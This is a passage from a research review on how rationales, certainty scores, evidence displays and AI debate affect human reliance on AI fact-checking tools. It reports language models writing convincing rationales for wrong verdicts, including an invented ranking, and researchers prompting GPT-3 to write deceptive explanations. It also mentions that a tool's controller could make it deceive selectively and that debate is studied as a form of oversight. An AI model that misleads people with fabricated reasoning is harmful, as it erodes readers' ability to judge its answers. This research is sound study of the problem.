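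| Publishing | Editing and summarising | Enough detail for a reader to repeat the check, with more for complicated verdicts |

Few of the fact-checkers cared how a tool found claims. A bad suggestion at this stage does little harm, because the fact-checker can ignore it. One Nigerian journalist had worked out that a debate-monitoring tool tended to flag figures and superlatives such as "highest" and "lowest". This rough understanding was enough for him to judge its suggestions.

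The fact-checkers wanted more once the tool began to gather evidence. They put great weight on primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics and original recordings, while automated systems often rely on news articles or Wikipedia. They wanted to open each source and confirm that the tool had reported it accurately. They also wanted to know what the tool had failed to find, because a missing figure may be a reason to call an expert.

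General descriptions of the technology did not help much at the verdict stage. One American journalist recalled a tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she could not understand. She would have preferred to be told plainly which posts the tool had searched, over what period and with which keywords. A Polish fact-checker wanted the exact moments in a video where the tool had detected manipulation, so she could check them herself and show her readers.

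Several fact-checkers found confidence percentages unhelpful, at least without a reason attached. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" asked one. Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a warning that the tool had relied on a scientist with several retracted papers. An Indian fact-checker disagreed, saying that a high score from a detection tool made him more confident in his suspicion that something was AI-generated. Some fact-checkers compared several tools' results for the same item, which is a sensible precaution unless the tools share the same weaknesses.

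Seven of the ten wanted to know where a tool came from, and especially what data its makers had trained it on. For those working outside English-speaking countries or with African accents, this was a practical question about reliability, because a tool that works well on American speech may fail on Nigerian speech. A fact-checker who knows what the training data contained can guess when to expect such failures.

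Fact-checkers want readers to be able to retrace every step of a published check. Some avoid paid tools because readers could not use them to repeat the check. The dashboard's rationales were not designed to meet this standard. A rationale can give good reasons for a verdict without listing the searches behind it or the sources the tool rejected.

Warren and colleagues cite the dashboard experiment as a sign that current explanations do little for fact-checkers. It is weak evidence for this because it included few journalists, and their accuracy was already high at the start. But the interviews suggest why a better test might reach the same result. Experienced journalists can spot emotional language with little help from highlights, and a summary of the reasons is of limited use to someone who intends to check the sources anyway.

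These are stated preferences from ten people, and nobody tested whether tools that met them would lead to better decisions. Three of the fact-checkers wanted explanations that were easy to understand and pass on to readers, even if these did not reflect how the tool really worked. Another worried that such a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Her concern is more serious for calibration, because an invented account of the tool's reasoning would be plausible and the fact-checker would be passing it on to readers.

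## Explanations that argue for a wrong verdict

Schmitt and colleagues' dashboard used rationales from human fact checks, so it could not show how people respond when a language model generates a rationale for its own wrong verdict. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested rationales that ChatGPT wrote, including those supporting its wrong verdicts.

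### ChatGPT's rationales against Wikipedia passages

Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection that people wrote from Wikipedia articles to fool other people. Judging each claim required information from at least two Wikipedia sentences, and the instructions discouraged participants from searching online.

The first of five groups of 16 saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had picked out, the third a rationale from ChatGPT, the fourth two rationales, one for each side, and the fifth both the passages and a rationale.

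ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023, so its accuracy is now mainly of historical interest. It judged 78% of the claims correctly when it could read the ten passages and 59.5% when it could not. The table splits people's accuracy by whether ChatGPT's one-sided rationale for the claim reached the right verdict, even for groups that never saw that rationale.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
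|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's rationale | 87% | 35% |
| Rationales for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and rationale | 87% | 43% |

Without this split, the rationale appears to help people as much as the passages do, and in less time. People who read the rationale were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read the passages and 59% for those who saw only the claim. Reading the rationale took one minute per claim, while reading the passages took two and a half.

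But when ChatGPT was wrong, its readers did worse than chance, accepting 65% of its verdicts. The rationale caused only part of this, since people who saw only the claim reached the same wrong answers 51% of the time. Compared with them, readers of the rationale agreed with ChatGPT 14 percentage points more often when it was wrong and 26 points more often when it was right. So they could partly tell right verdicts from wrong ones, though they spent about as long on the wrong rationales as on the right ones.

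Participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict, scoring about 78%, because per 100 claims they rejected roughly ten right verdicts and only eight wrong ones. When they rejected a right verdict, the most common reason was personal knowledge or a guess. One participant overruled ChatGPT about a music room at Alcatraz based on a tour they only partly remembered.

Each person saw only about four wrong verdicts, so the 35% is based on around 70 judgements. The drop from the claim-only group was statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain.

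### How a wrong rationale persuades

One of the false claims was that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees, led them to four World Series titles, and ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. All of this is right except the ranking, which should be fifth. ChatGPT wrote one rationale for the claim and one against it, and the two show how a wrong rationale can persuade.

ChatGPT's rationales typically opened by stating whether the claim was true or false. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the rest of the paragraph tends to support the opening verdict, whether or not that verdict is right.

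Both rationales cited Wikipedia and said Torre had 2,326 wins. The unsound one said he ranked third in wins and had managed the Yankees from 1996 to 2007, while the sound one said he ranked fifth and had won six pennants and four World Series. ChatGPT had invented the third-place ranking, but the win total and dates given with it were real.

To check the ranking, the reader would have to find a list of managers by wins, and someone who used the tool to save time has little reason to do that. They can quickly see that the unsound rationale is clear, specific and sourced, but those qualities don't make it faithful or correct. Participants who trusted ChatGPT often commented that its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they went along with it because they knew nothing about the topic.

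Some explanations contradicted the wrong verdicts they were meant to support. ChatGPT rated as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a former chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was interred in the Bronx. One participant commented that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. Contradictions like this accounted for about 41% of the cases in which readers of a rationale correctly overruled it.

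Readers can easily spot a contradiction using the paragraph alone, but the false ranking is hard to spot because the paragraph leaves out the fact they need. If newer models contradict themselves less often, as seems likely, their readers will lose the clue that helped these participants most.

### Separating the rationale from the verdict

Si and colleagues had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without a rationale. Their participants might have followed a bare "true" or "false" just as readily, in which case the rationale would not be to blame.

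*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that did make this comparison, using a chatbot's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was internally inconsistent than when it had no explanation.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested the same thing with news headlines. In their preregistered experiment, 589 Americans rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise each rating. Some saw only a label calling the headline true or false, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older model than the one behind ChatGPT. Everyone received some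 right and some wrong feedback.

The averages below follow from the coefficients of the regression in the paper.

| Feedback | Belief in true headlines | Belief in false headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict alone | 3.62 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Right verdict with rationale | 3.77 | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict alone | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict with rationale | 2.36 | 2.64 | −0.28 |

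The wrong verdict misled people more than the rationale for it did. Changing the verdict from right to wrong, with no rationale given, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, lowered belief in true ones by 1.01 and nearly eliminated discernment. Adding a rationale for the wrong verdict moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction for both kinds of headline, so people believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones.

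(The paper gives larger figures for the added effect of a rationale, 0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones. Both are interaction terms, which compare the effect of a rationale across conditions, so neither is the change in rating that a reader would have shown.)

Another 610 people rated trivia statements instead of headlines. For them, adding a rationale to a wrong verdict had no significant extra effect. The verdict alone moved belief in false statements by 1.19 points, more than it did for headlines. Perhaps people knew so little about the trivia that they accepted the AI's verdict without needing a rationale. Rationales may matter more when readers have some reason to doubt the verdict.

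Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. For headlines, ratings moved by about 0.7 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.4 after an honest one. They suggest that novelty or emotional content may make deceptive explanations more persuasive. Ratings may also have had more room to move in the deceptive direction. A false headline already rated 1.7 can fall by at most 0.7 points after an honest explanation but can rise by up to 3.3 after a deceptive one.

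### Bad logic and bad facts

Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by logical validity. They counted an explanation as valid if, assuming it was true, the AI's verdict on the headline had to be correct. One of ChatGPT's explanations in the earlier experiment fails this test. It disputed the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, citing proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one had already been there.

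When the AI called false headlines true, invalid explanations were less persuasive than valid ones. Average belief was about 2.35 with an invalid explanation and 2.58 with a valid one, a significant difference in the regression (p = 0.02). Even 2.35 is well above the 1.6 or 1.7 that the same headlines received with a right verdict, so the wrong verdict still raised belief when its explanation was invalid. For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference. It is not entirely clear which ratings went into this analysis, because the text limits it to people who saw explanations but the table lists all 11,780 ratings in the headline experiment.

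The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That might have helped with the Neptune rationale, but it would not help with the claim about Joe Torre's ranking, which is factually wrong. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting the wrong explanations, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it when the AI gave reasons for calling it true.

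### Mistakes and deliberate deception

These experiments produced their wrong explanations in different ways. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each claim was true, and it sometimes got the answer wrong. Danry and colleagues made GPT-3 argue for the wrong answer by having it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because…" for a false headline, or "This is FALSE because…" for a true one. "Deceptive" therefore describes the task the researchers gave GPT-3 and doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive.

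The researchers also chose the explanations carefully. The model wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. The researchers ranked them automatically, checked the best ones and kept one of each kind for 28 headlines. Someone running a disinformation campaign could do much the same, but an ordinary fact-checking tool shows whatever it writes, so the experiment may overstate how persuasive an accidental error from the same model would be. Accidental errors are still dangerous because they tend to occur on difficult claims, where readers are least able to notice them.

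A reader can't tell from the explanation whether a wrong verdict is a mistake or a deception, but the difference matters for calibrating trust. If a tool makes honest mistakes at a steady rate, its past accuracy is a useful guide to how far to trust it. But someone who controls the tool and wants to deceive can let it be right about everything except the one claim they care about, and its good record then makes readers more likely to believe the false verdict.

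### Showing the case for both sides

Most remedies for overreliance either get people to weigh the evidence for themselves or help them understand the AI and how reliable it is, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026). Two-sided explanations do the first. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT explain why each claim was true and, separately, why it was false, then showed the two explanations side by side without saying which one ChatGPT favoured.

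When ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was wrong, people's accuracy rose from 35% with the single rationale to 56% with the pair, but when it was right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. Both changes were statistically significant. Because ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, adding the second rationale would correct about five answers per 100 claims and introduce about eleven errors.

The balance depends on the tool. If *p* is the share of claims that it gets right, the pair of rationales wins when

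21 × (1 − *p*) > 14 × *p*

which means when *p* is below 60%. ChatGPT was about that accurate when it had no passages to read. The newer chatbot that He and colleagues tested was right about 80% to 91% of headlines, and at that level the single rationale would come out well ahead, assuming that people responded to it in the same way.

There is little evidence that the extra errors on right verdicts came with better judgement. Showing both sides made people much less inclined to agree with ChatGPT, but hardly improved their sensitivity (the ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones). Treating agreement with ChatGPT's verdict as acceptance, sensitivity was about 0.74 with the single rationale and 0.76 with the pair. The criterion, which is lower when people agree more readily, rose from −0.76 to −0.23. Sensitivity was somewhat higher with the passages, at about 0.91. These are rough figures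 from group averages, and the groups were small.

One reason for the weak result is that a two-sided display always includes a rationale for the wrong answer. For every claim, ChatGPT had to write the kind of text that Danry and colleagues call deceptive. Some of these rationales were convincing, such as the one about Joe Torre's third place, and misled people whom a single correct rationale would probably have persuaded.

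At other times the model argued for the wrong verdict badly, which helped people judge the claim. In about 27% of cases, they decided by noticing that both explanations supported the same answer. One false claim concerned "the only verified original sled prop" from *Citizen Kane*, and even the explanation in its favour included the fact that there was more than one sled. More often, in about 42% of cases, people chose whichever side seemed more convincing. If a model could argue any position competently, they would have only that second method.

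### Debates with newer models

Researchers have since tested a fuller version of the idea, in which two copies of a model argue over several rounds and a person decides which is right. Most of this work comes from AI safety, where debate has been proposed as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. The studies usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time.

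Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, applied this set-up to a task close to fact-checking. Their 68 participants, half with mainstream views of COVID-19 and half sceptics, judged claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, drawing on reference sources, and participants could question it between rounds.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was clear for people with mainstream views. Sceptics improved with both methods, with no significant difference between the two.

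With a single adviser, people finished with the right answer about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong (combining the paper's subgroups). These figures are close to the 87% and 35% for ChatGPT's rationales two years earlier, even though the later study used a newer model and different claims, and let people ask questions.

So debate's overall lead depends heavily on an adviser that is wrong half the time. If the adviser had been right 80% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have averaged about 75% accuracy, more than with debate. The two methods would be tied if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. An even split suits research on supervising an AI that may be arguing for anything, but it is a poor model of a fact-checking tool, which is usually meant to give the right answer and usually does.

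Debate also left people with better-calibrated confidence than the single adviser did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering "50% sure" would give 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with the adviser, so the adviser left them worse at judging whether they were right than if they had always answered "50% sure". Here too, an adviser that was right more often would presumably have done less harm.

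The most recent test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate and chose again. The researchers required each debater to keep to a consistent line, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards agreeing. This requirement removed the accidental clue that had helped readers of ChatGPT's paired rationales.

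Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The gain is encouraging, but the debate group started below chance and ended only a little above it. Judging by the percentages, that group had about 92 people, too few to distinguish 57.6% from guessing. The two groups' final scores differed by only 9 points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size.

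More encouragingly, people who felt sure after reading both sides of a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the participants who had read a debate on the same question they were answering, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence.

A debate also takes much more of the reader's time than a rationale does. The sessions run by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people reading ChatGPT's one-sided rationales.

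## Evidence inside the tool and explanations of its uncertainty

A debate gives readers only the evidence that the debaters choose to quote. A tool could instead show the documents behind its verdict on the same screen. It could also explain why it is unsure, as several professional fact-checkers wanted when they complained about bare confidence percentages. Jingyi Sun and three of the researchers who interviewed those fact-checkers tested both ideas on 208 crowdworkers in *Show me the evidence*.

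### Eight claims and two buttons

Each participant saw eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already checked. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict, a certainty score and two boxes that opened to show excerpts from online documents. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model that anyone can download and run, produced the verdicts from the same two documents.

Warren and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of about 70. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the certainty score, and a control group saw one sentence restating the verdict and the score. Everyone could open the documents.

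For each claim, people chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". The researchers first planned to ask whether the claim was true or false. But when they tried this on three people who thought aloud as they worked, all three tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. So the researchers changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim. The new question suits a study of reliance, but the early trial suggests that people who have the evidence and enough time to read it may have little use for the AI's verdict.

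| Claim (shortened) | Verdict | Certainty | Verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% of Americans and 82% of gun owners support background checks for all gun buyers | True | 76% | Yes |
| A satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas | False | 67% | Yes |
| A scone can equal a third of a person's daily calories | True | 35% | Yes |
| A windmill could never repay the energy spent on building it | False | 31% | Yes |
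| All tea bags contain harmful microplastics | True | 73% | No |
| Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland | False | 78% | No |
| Cristiano Ronaldo was the only captain without a rainbow armband at Euro 2020 | True | 29% | No |
| The economy is the top issue for college students | False | 49% | No |

The researchers picked the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong, and so that right and wrong verdicts were equally likely to have a certainty above 50%.

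### Where the certainty scores came from

Before a language model produces a word, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Warren and colleagues took the probabilities of three possible labels ("true", "false" and "not enough information") and calculated their entropy:

**Entropy:** u = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each label, and the sum runs over all three. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one label has all the probability, and reaches its maximum of about 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) when the three labels are equally likely.

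The paper does not explain how the researchers converted entropy into the percentages on the screen. The windmill's 31% is unlikely to be the probability of "false", because the most probable of three labels always has a probability of at least 33%. A natural conversion would be to divide the entropy by its maximum and subtract the result from 1. If the model then gave "false" a probability of 74% and the other two labels 13% each, the entropy would be about 0.75 and the screen would show 31%.

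Participants, however, were told that a certainty of 99% meant very high confidence that the verdict was correct, and 1% meant very low confidence. Someone who read 31% this way would think the "false" verdict was probably wrong, when the model may have strongly favoured it. Designers can avoid this problem by checking how often verdicts with a given score turn out to be right, and showing users that figure instead. Zhang and colleagues had done roughly this in their income experiment.

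### Two explanations for a windmill

The windmill claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. One of the two documents was about a meme that misquoted a Canadian professor. In the full passage, he wrote that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The other document stated that wind turbines generate at least as much energy over their working lives as they take to produce.

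The researchers gave the model three worked examples and asked it to justify its verdict from the documents. Its explanation was sensible and covered the misquotation, the three-year figure and the statement about turbines' working lives.

The explanation of the certainty score took two steps, using a method called CLUE that the same team had developed. The software first looked for pairs of phrases that agreed or conflicted, comparing the claim with each document and the documents with each other. The model then described how each pair had affected its certainty. For the windmill, it gave three points:

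- One document denied that the professor had said windmills would "never generate" the energy, which made "false" more certain.
- The phrase "will 'never generate' the energy invested" resembled the claim, which made "false" less certain.
- The phrase "expended to" resembled "invested in building", which also made "false" less certain.

Shared wording is a poor reason for doubt here, because the document repeated the claim's words to correct the misquotation. If the explanation is faithful, the model became less certain because the rebuttal quoted the claim. A reader who noticed this could reasonably trust the verdict more than the score of 31% suggests, but noticing it in five minutes is a lot to expect of a crowdworker.

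This explanation omitted the best reason for doubt, which was that the professor had accepted that a badly placed windmill might not repay its energy. The claim was only that a windmill *could* fail to do so. The explanation of the verdict includes his remark, but as part of the case for "false".

Other certainty explanations were even harder to understand. The one for the tea bags consisted of three reasons to doubt the verdict, including a quotation that began "Yes, but not all tea bags", yet the certainty score was 73%. The one for Lagan Valley also consisted of three reasons for doubt, yet the score was 78%. One participant's description of some of the AI's output as "very contradictory and confused" seems fair.

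### What people accepted

| | Certainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 35.7% |
| Gap (points) | 39.3 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 37.7 |

People accepted right verdicts much more often than wrong ones. The type of explanation had no significant effect on either rate, and the gap between the rates was nearly the same in all three groups, as was sensitivity, at about 1.0. Trust, measured on a scale from 10 to 50, did not differ significantly either. It averaged 33.4 with explanations of certainty, 33.9 with explanations of the verdict and 32.0 with neither.

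People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful (3.8 or 3.9 out of 5) than the sentence that restated the verdict and score (3.3). A company that relied on user feedback would probably add explanations to its tool, even though they did not measurably improve people's decisions.

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can also see the evidence. The results are compatible with this but don't establish it. People accepted wrong verdicts 4 points more often when they read an explanation of the verdict than when they didn't. Statistics in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun's doctoral thesis, imply a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 13. The upper end would be about as bad as the effect of ChatGPT's rationales in Si and colleagues'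 experiment.

A more basic problem is that all three groups had the documents, so the experiment can't show that the documents protected anyone from wrong verdicts.

They plausibly did, because the documents contradicted all four wrong verdicts. The model rated the claim about Lagan Valley false, for example, although one of its documents concluded that it was "fair to say" that the valley was among the least wooded areas. Anyone who opened that document could see the mistake. But in this case the model had the right evidence and reasoned badly from it. If a tool retrieves a misleading document and summarises it accurately, a user who opens the document will find support for the wrong verdict. On breaking news, where Full Fact found many of the chatbots' errors, there may be no good document to retrieve.

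The acceptance rates also depend on the alternative to accepting. People could choose "Do more research" without doing any research or losing pay, since everyone earned the same £4.50. Someone who declined a right verdict may have thought it was probably right but not wanted to publish it yet. In a follow-up question, people said whether the AI was wrong or more information was needed, but the reported acceptance rates don't separate these answers. The 27% of right verdicts that people declined therefore includes both underreliance and ordinary caution.

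That caution could be useful in a newsroom. Suppose a tool is right on 85 claims out of 100, and journalists accept its verdicts at the same rates as these participants. They would accept about 62 right verdicts and 5 wrong ones, and research the other 32 or so. Of the verdicts they accepted, 8% would be wrong, compared with 15% if they accepted everything. But they would have to do a lot of extra research, mostly on claims the tool had already judged correctly.

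But those rates come from an experiment in which half the tool's verdicts were wrong, making it no better than a coin flip on true-or-false questions. People who saw fewer mistakes might accept more of the tool's verdicts, including the wrong ones. The rates for right and wrong verdicts are also based on only four claims each, and four different mistakes could have been much harder to spot.

### Certainty in numbers and in words

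The certainty scores changed people's decisions. Participants accepted 62.6% of verdicts with a score above 50% and 46.5% of those with a lower score. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a similar response to confidence scores indicated better calibration because the scores were accurate. In this study it couldn't help, because the researchers had chosen claims for which the scores were no guide to whether the verdict was right. The average certainty was 52% for the four right verdicts and 57% for the four wrong ones.

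Participants had no way to know this, so it would be unfair to call their response a mistake. But it means a tool with badly calibrated confidence can change how much people rely on it about as easily as a well-calibrated one. The effect is also easy to miss if researchers only ask people about it, since participants named the certainty score as a basis for only 31% of their decisions.

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, and the wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would do so depending on the phrase that introduced the answer.

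| Phrase before the answer | Share relying on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages go up in steps of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. That is too few to conclude that "fairly sure" is more convincing than "pretty sure", but the difference between 4% and 96% is far too large to be due to chance.

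Warren and colleagues also report that hedging reduced overreliance in a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, which put hedges like the one in its title before a language model's answers. But in their next paper, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues review several studies and conclude that only some types of information about uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately.

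A hedge, like a confidence score, can improve calibration only if it carries information about whether the answer is right. If a chatbot began every answer with "I'm not sure, but", people would accept fewer of its answers, right and wrong alike.

### Who opened the documents

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% of those who read explanations of certainty and 57% of those who read explanations of the verdict.

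The explanations quoted the documents, so people may have felt they had already seen the important parts. Relying on the quotations saves time, but it means people see only the evidence the tool selects. For the tea bags, the explanation of the verdict quoted a passage about "the vast majority of brands" but left out the strongest evidence against the verdict, a statement that some tea bags contain no plastic.

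Participants also reported what they had based each decision on, and could choose several things.

| Basis for the decision | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 67.8% |
| AI's explanation | 51.8% |
| AI's verdict | 41.1% |
| AI's certainty | 31.0% |
| Own knowledge | 20.3% |

People who read explanations of the verdict were much less likely to open every document than people who saw no explanation, yet they reported using the evidence slightly more often (71% of the time, compared with 68%). Some of them may have counted the quotations in the explanation as evidence.

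According to Sun's thesis, people accepted 50% of verdicts when they reported using the evidence and 64% when they did not. Reading the evidence may make people more critical, or people may turn to it because they already doubt the verdict. The thesis does not give these figures separately for right and wrong verdicts, so the lower rate might reflect better judgement or simply more caution. The most useful analysis still to be done on the data is to distinguish between these last two explanations, and the researchers recorded everything needed to do it.

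The researchers also hid the names of the sources and told participants to assume that all the documents were reasonably reliable, to keep opinions of particular outlets from affecting the results. Many participants missed having the names and tried to guess how good a source was from its format, its language and especially its use of statistics. Some took the presence of figures as a sign of quality, which is risky because false claims can include figures too.

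In the tea bag example, both documents came from companies that sell plastic-free tea bags and so have a commercial reason to worry people about plastic ones. An attentive reader could have worked this out because the companies' names remained in the excerpts, but the instruction to treat every document as reliable would have discouraged readers from trying.

### Trust figures that cannot all be right

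The experiment's results on trust contain an error. Across all participants, the paper reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and how often people accepted its verdicts, which seemed to show that trust scores weakly predicted behaviour. But it also reports a negative correlation in each of the three groups: −0.35 with explanations of certainty, −0.17 with explanations of the verdict and −0.35 with neither.

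The groups had similar average trust and similar acceptance rates, so combining them should give a correlation of about −0.3, not 0.425. The overall correlation could have been positive despite negative correlations within each group if one group had both trusted the tool far more and accepted far more verdicts than the others. A sign error alone can't explain the discrepancy either, because correlations of 0.35, 0.17 and 0.35 would combine to about 0.3, which is still too low.

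This problem remains in the published version of the paper. Sun's thesis, submitted in July 2026, reprints that version with the same four correlations but now calls the trust scores "subjective reliance". Without a correction or the raw data, readers cannot tell which figures are wrong. The paper's correlations between trust and the use of explanations or evidence also deserve caution, because they depend on the same trust scores. The problem does not affect the acceptance rates, which don't use those scores.

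### Evidence that users have to look for

Most chatbots offer links instead of showing documents on the same screen. In a 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether links help. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, clickable sources or both.

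Sources increased users' reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did. Sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, which explanations did not, and few transparency features have had both effects.

This happened even though people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, according to Warren and colleagues. They suggest that the credibility of the sources, which Kim and colleagues had checked for quality, influenced people. Seeing links may also prompt people to think harder about an answer, or the few people who clicked could account for much of the effect. For example, if 70% of people would accept a wrong answer, and a quarter of those people clicked and half of those who clicked changed their minds, acceptance would fall to about 61%.

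The benefit would probably be smaller with an ordinary chatbot, whose sources nobody has checked. Sources may also have had a drawback in the experiment. When people saw sources, explanations or both, they were more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask the model a follow-up question.

Kim and colleagues' finding that people relied less on answers with inconsistent explanations also calls for some caution. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency. The researchers used naturally occurring inconsistencies instead of adding them at random, so those three answers may have been less convincing for other reasons.

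Another way to offer evidence is a verification button, which Penn State researchers tested in the 2026 experiment that also found people less alert to a machine's limits when it chats like a person. They had 477 people talk to a fake health assistant that gave some false information, such as that ginger works better than chemotherapy against cancer. Digital Trends reports that seeing the button alone made almost no difference. People who clicked it and checked the claims trusted the assistant less and found its information less credible. When people were free to choose, exactly half clicked.

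Lower belief was the right response to false information about cancer. But people who clicked may already have been more doubtful, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the checking, as with ChatGPT's optional opinions of headlines. The report also doesn't mention whether people who checked a false claim later doubted the assistant's true claims.

A UK survey by the Association of Online Publishers found that 26% of users click on the links in a chatbot's answer to check it, according to The Brussels Times. Publishers want people to visit their sites, and survey answers may not match behavior, but the figure is close to the rate in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment.

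| Where the evidence was | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Links in a model's answers to health questions, 2024 experiment | Clicks on sources | About 7% |
| Links in Theta's answers, 2025 experiment | Answers with at least one source clicked | 22–28% |
| Links in chatbot answers, UK survey | Users who report clicking | 26% |
| Links in Google's AI search mode, UK survey | Users who report clicking | 34% |
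| Links in ordinary search results, UK survey | Users who report clicking | 41% |
| Verification button in a health chat | People who clicked when free to choose | 50% |
| Documents on the same screen, with an explanation | People who opened both for every claim | 55–57% |
| Documents on the same screen, no explanation | People who opened both for every claim | 83% |

These rates measure different things, but the contrast between links and documents on the same screen is probably real. Warren and colleagues used the strictest measure, counting only people who opened 16 documents, and still found the highest rates. Their documents were short excerpts that opened with one click and didn't take the reader to another website. The participants were also paid to evaluate an AI system, unlike most people who ask a chatbot a question. Because the source names were hidden, they had to read a document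 to judge its quality.

Ordinary users can often see the name of a source, and many seem to stop there. In the UK survey, 90% of people would believe a chatbot's answer if they recognised its source as trustworthy, compared with 10% if they recognised it as untrustworthy and 25% if it was neither. About a third reported going no further when they highly trusted the source, and about as many when they highly distrusted it. Judging an answer by its source is reasonable if the source supports the answer. But serious sourcing problems were common in the public broadcasters' test, and readers who see a trusted name and don't click can't tell which answers have them.

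## AI fact-checks on X

On X, the social media platform formerly called Twitter, users choose whether to request a fact-check, whereas in experiments researchers decide which verdicts people see. Users can tag a chatbot such as Grok or Perplexity under a post and get a public reply, usually within minutes. They may also find a Community Note under the post, a short correction that X displays only after volunteers have rated it helpful. AI now writes many of these notes. Readers of a chatbot's reply can judge it by the bot's name and the text, while readers of a note also know that other people have approved it.

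### Asking a bot under a post

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events. In *Grok is this true*, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported a total of almost 1.4 million but the same percentage.

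*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, in all languages, from its first 12 weeks on X. A language model sorted the requests by purpose and classed 17.8% as attempts to verify something. This is more than twice the share that Renault and colleagues found, probably because the two teams defined and counted requests differently.

In the sample, 76.8% of users appeared only once, which Bobek and colleagues describe as "widespread but shallow" adoption. But Renault and colleagues' figures imply that users interacted with the two bots about 22 million times in roughly eight months. The sample therefore probably contains only a small fraction of all requests, so someone who asked Grok ten times could easily appear in it only once.

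Grok typically replied in under three minutes. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so a wrong answer usually misleads few people besides the person who asked.

### How far the bots agree

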